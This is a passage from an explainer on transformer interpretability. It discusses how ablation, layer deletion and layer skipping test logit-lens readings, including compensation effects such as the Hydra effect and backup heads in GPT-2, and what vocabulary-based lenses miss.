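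McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of changing a block was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the change also disrupts later layers that depend on the block. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

They traced the mismatch to two reactions. When they ablated an attention block, a later attention block often increased its own contribution, which they call the Hydra effect. In addition, late feed-forward blocks often lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The following made-up numbers show how the two reactions combine:

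| Contribution to the top token's logit | Intact model | First block ablated |
|---|---|---|
| First attention block | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention block | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The first block contributes 2 points, but removing it lowers the sum by only 0.6, because the later blocks make up for the other 1.4 points, or 70%. McGrath and colleagues measured roughly the same share at middle layers, where this compensation was strongest. At layer 23, the direct effect of the ablated attention block explained 92% of the variation in how later layers responded.

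The same reaction would change the result in the earlier example, where "Paris" led "the" by 2, 5 and 1 points after the last three layers. Removing layer 5 put "the" ahead only because layer 6 still subtracted its full 4 points. If layer 6 subtracted only 1 point from the smaller lead, "Paris" would stay ahead by 1. An intervention can therefore leave the prediction unchanged even though the removed layer contributed to it in the normal run.

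McGrath and colleagues found the reverse problem in early layers, where ablation had large total effects but the layers' direct effects were close to zero. These layers' updates mattered because later layers used them, but decoding the updates into tokens would have shown almost no sign of this. The experiment examined individual updates rather than complete hidden states, and covered only one model and one type of prompt. But in a model like GPT-2, the logit lens decodes the sum of the embedding and such updates, so it can fail to show the same early contributions.

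GPT-2 compensates for missing components too. A standard test sentence, quoted in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The 12-layer GPT-2 gets about 80% of such sentences right. Each attention block contains several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), researchers identified the heads that produce the answer. Some of them, the name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally don't copy the name started copying it.

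The GPT-2 researchers suspected that dropout had taught the model to compensate for damaged components. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They speculate that compensation might be useful if training occasionally damages a component, but they did not test this.

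### Removing and skipping whole layers

Deleting a layer is a cruder intervention, but it directly tests whether later layers matter once an early reading matches the output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust.

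Single-layer deletions show that a model can often do without one particular layer, but they don't show that it can do without all the later ones. If each deletion removed 5% of the remaining accuracy, deleting twelve layers would leave 54% of the original accuracy. Other layers may also compensate for a deleted layer, which would hide part of its contribution.

Based on these and other experiments on eight models, Lad and colleagues propose that the models process text in four stages. The third stage begins around the middle of the network, where the hidden states become more closely aligned with the vocabulary. This would help explain why the logit lens often works poorly on the first half.

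*No Free Swap* (2026) swapped each of the 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer version of GPT-2 and measured how far each swap moved the output distribution. Counting from 0, layers 3 to 12 were similar enough to form one group, and layers 13 to 23 formed another. Every swap that involved the first or last layer moved the output by a KL divergence of more than 2. The researchers suggest that late layers specialise in predicting the output. Many of the layers after the midpoint therefore do something that the middle layers do not, even at positions where the top token no longer changes.

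*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed school mathematics problems, and recorded the largest change in the output probabilities. Skipping a layer in the second half substantially changed the prediction at the current position but had very little effect on predictions for later tokens. The small effect on later tokens fits Yom Din and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 works fairly well without late attention. The substantial effect at the current position counts against the idea that a prediction is complete by the middle of the network.

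BERT has had far less testing of this kind. *Transformer Layers as Painters* skipped layers in BERT-large but did not compare the effects with lens readings. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested ESM2, a protein-sequence model that, like BERT, learns by filling in masked positions. Skipping early layers usually changed later computation a lot, though one region of early layers had weak effects, and skipping later layers often had only a minor effect. This test measured how layers influence other layers, not how they affect prediction accuracy, and protein sequences are very different data from text.

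No known study tests whether lens readings of BERT predict the effect of an intervention, though one may exist. A simple test would use pairs of sentences, each with a masked word. Researchers could copy the state at the mask position from one sentence to the other at each layer, and check whether the output changes to the token that the fitted linear map predicted from the copied state. Because BERT's attention runs in both directions, the copied state would also affect other positions, and researchers would need to measure those effects separately.

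### What the vocabulary cannot show

Even where interventions confirm a reading, the reading covers only the part of a hidden state that the lens expresses as tokens. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, estimated how much this leaves out. They gave three vision-language models a picture and a question such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?", and asked for a one-word answer. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from the hidden states and from the final logits.

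The probes recovered nearly every detail from the best hidden layer with almost perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question did not mention. Only the position of the object in question was harder to recover. The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", mainly contained information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. When the probes had more of the final logits, they could also recover the sphere's material and size.

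A table of top tokens omits much of the information in the hidden state, some of which is in the lower-ranked logits. As with any probe, the presence of this information doesn't mean the model uses all of it to answer.

Relevant information may also be at another position. A fact about a person may first appear in the state at the person's name, while the lens reads the last word of the prompt. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a "handoff" at specific layers, where attention moves such attributes to the last token. Before that layer, a reading at the last position can miss a fact the network has already retrieved, much as "plasma" could not appear in GPT-2's reading until attention had brought it over. In the exam experiment, the model could still find the options A to D after an early patch from a film review, so it must have retrieved them from other positions in later layers.

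Many concepts have no token of their own. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", the response of plants and animals to day length, which a model may split into several tokens. If the lens shows only "photo", the state might represent photoperiodism, photography or something else. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for the Jacobian lens, but it also affects the logit lens and the tuned lens, because all three score the same vocabulary. The problem makes it hard to design an intervention for such a concept from the reading alone, since changing the state along the direction for "photo" could affect every word that begins with it.
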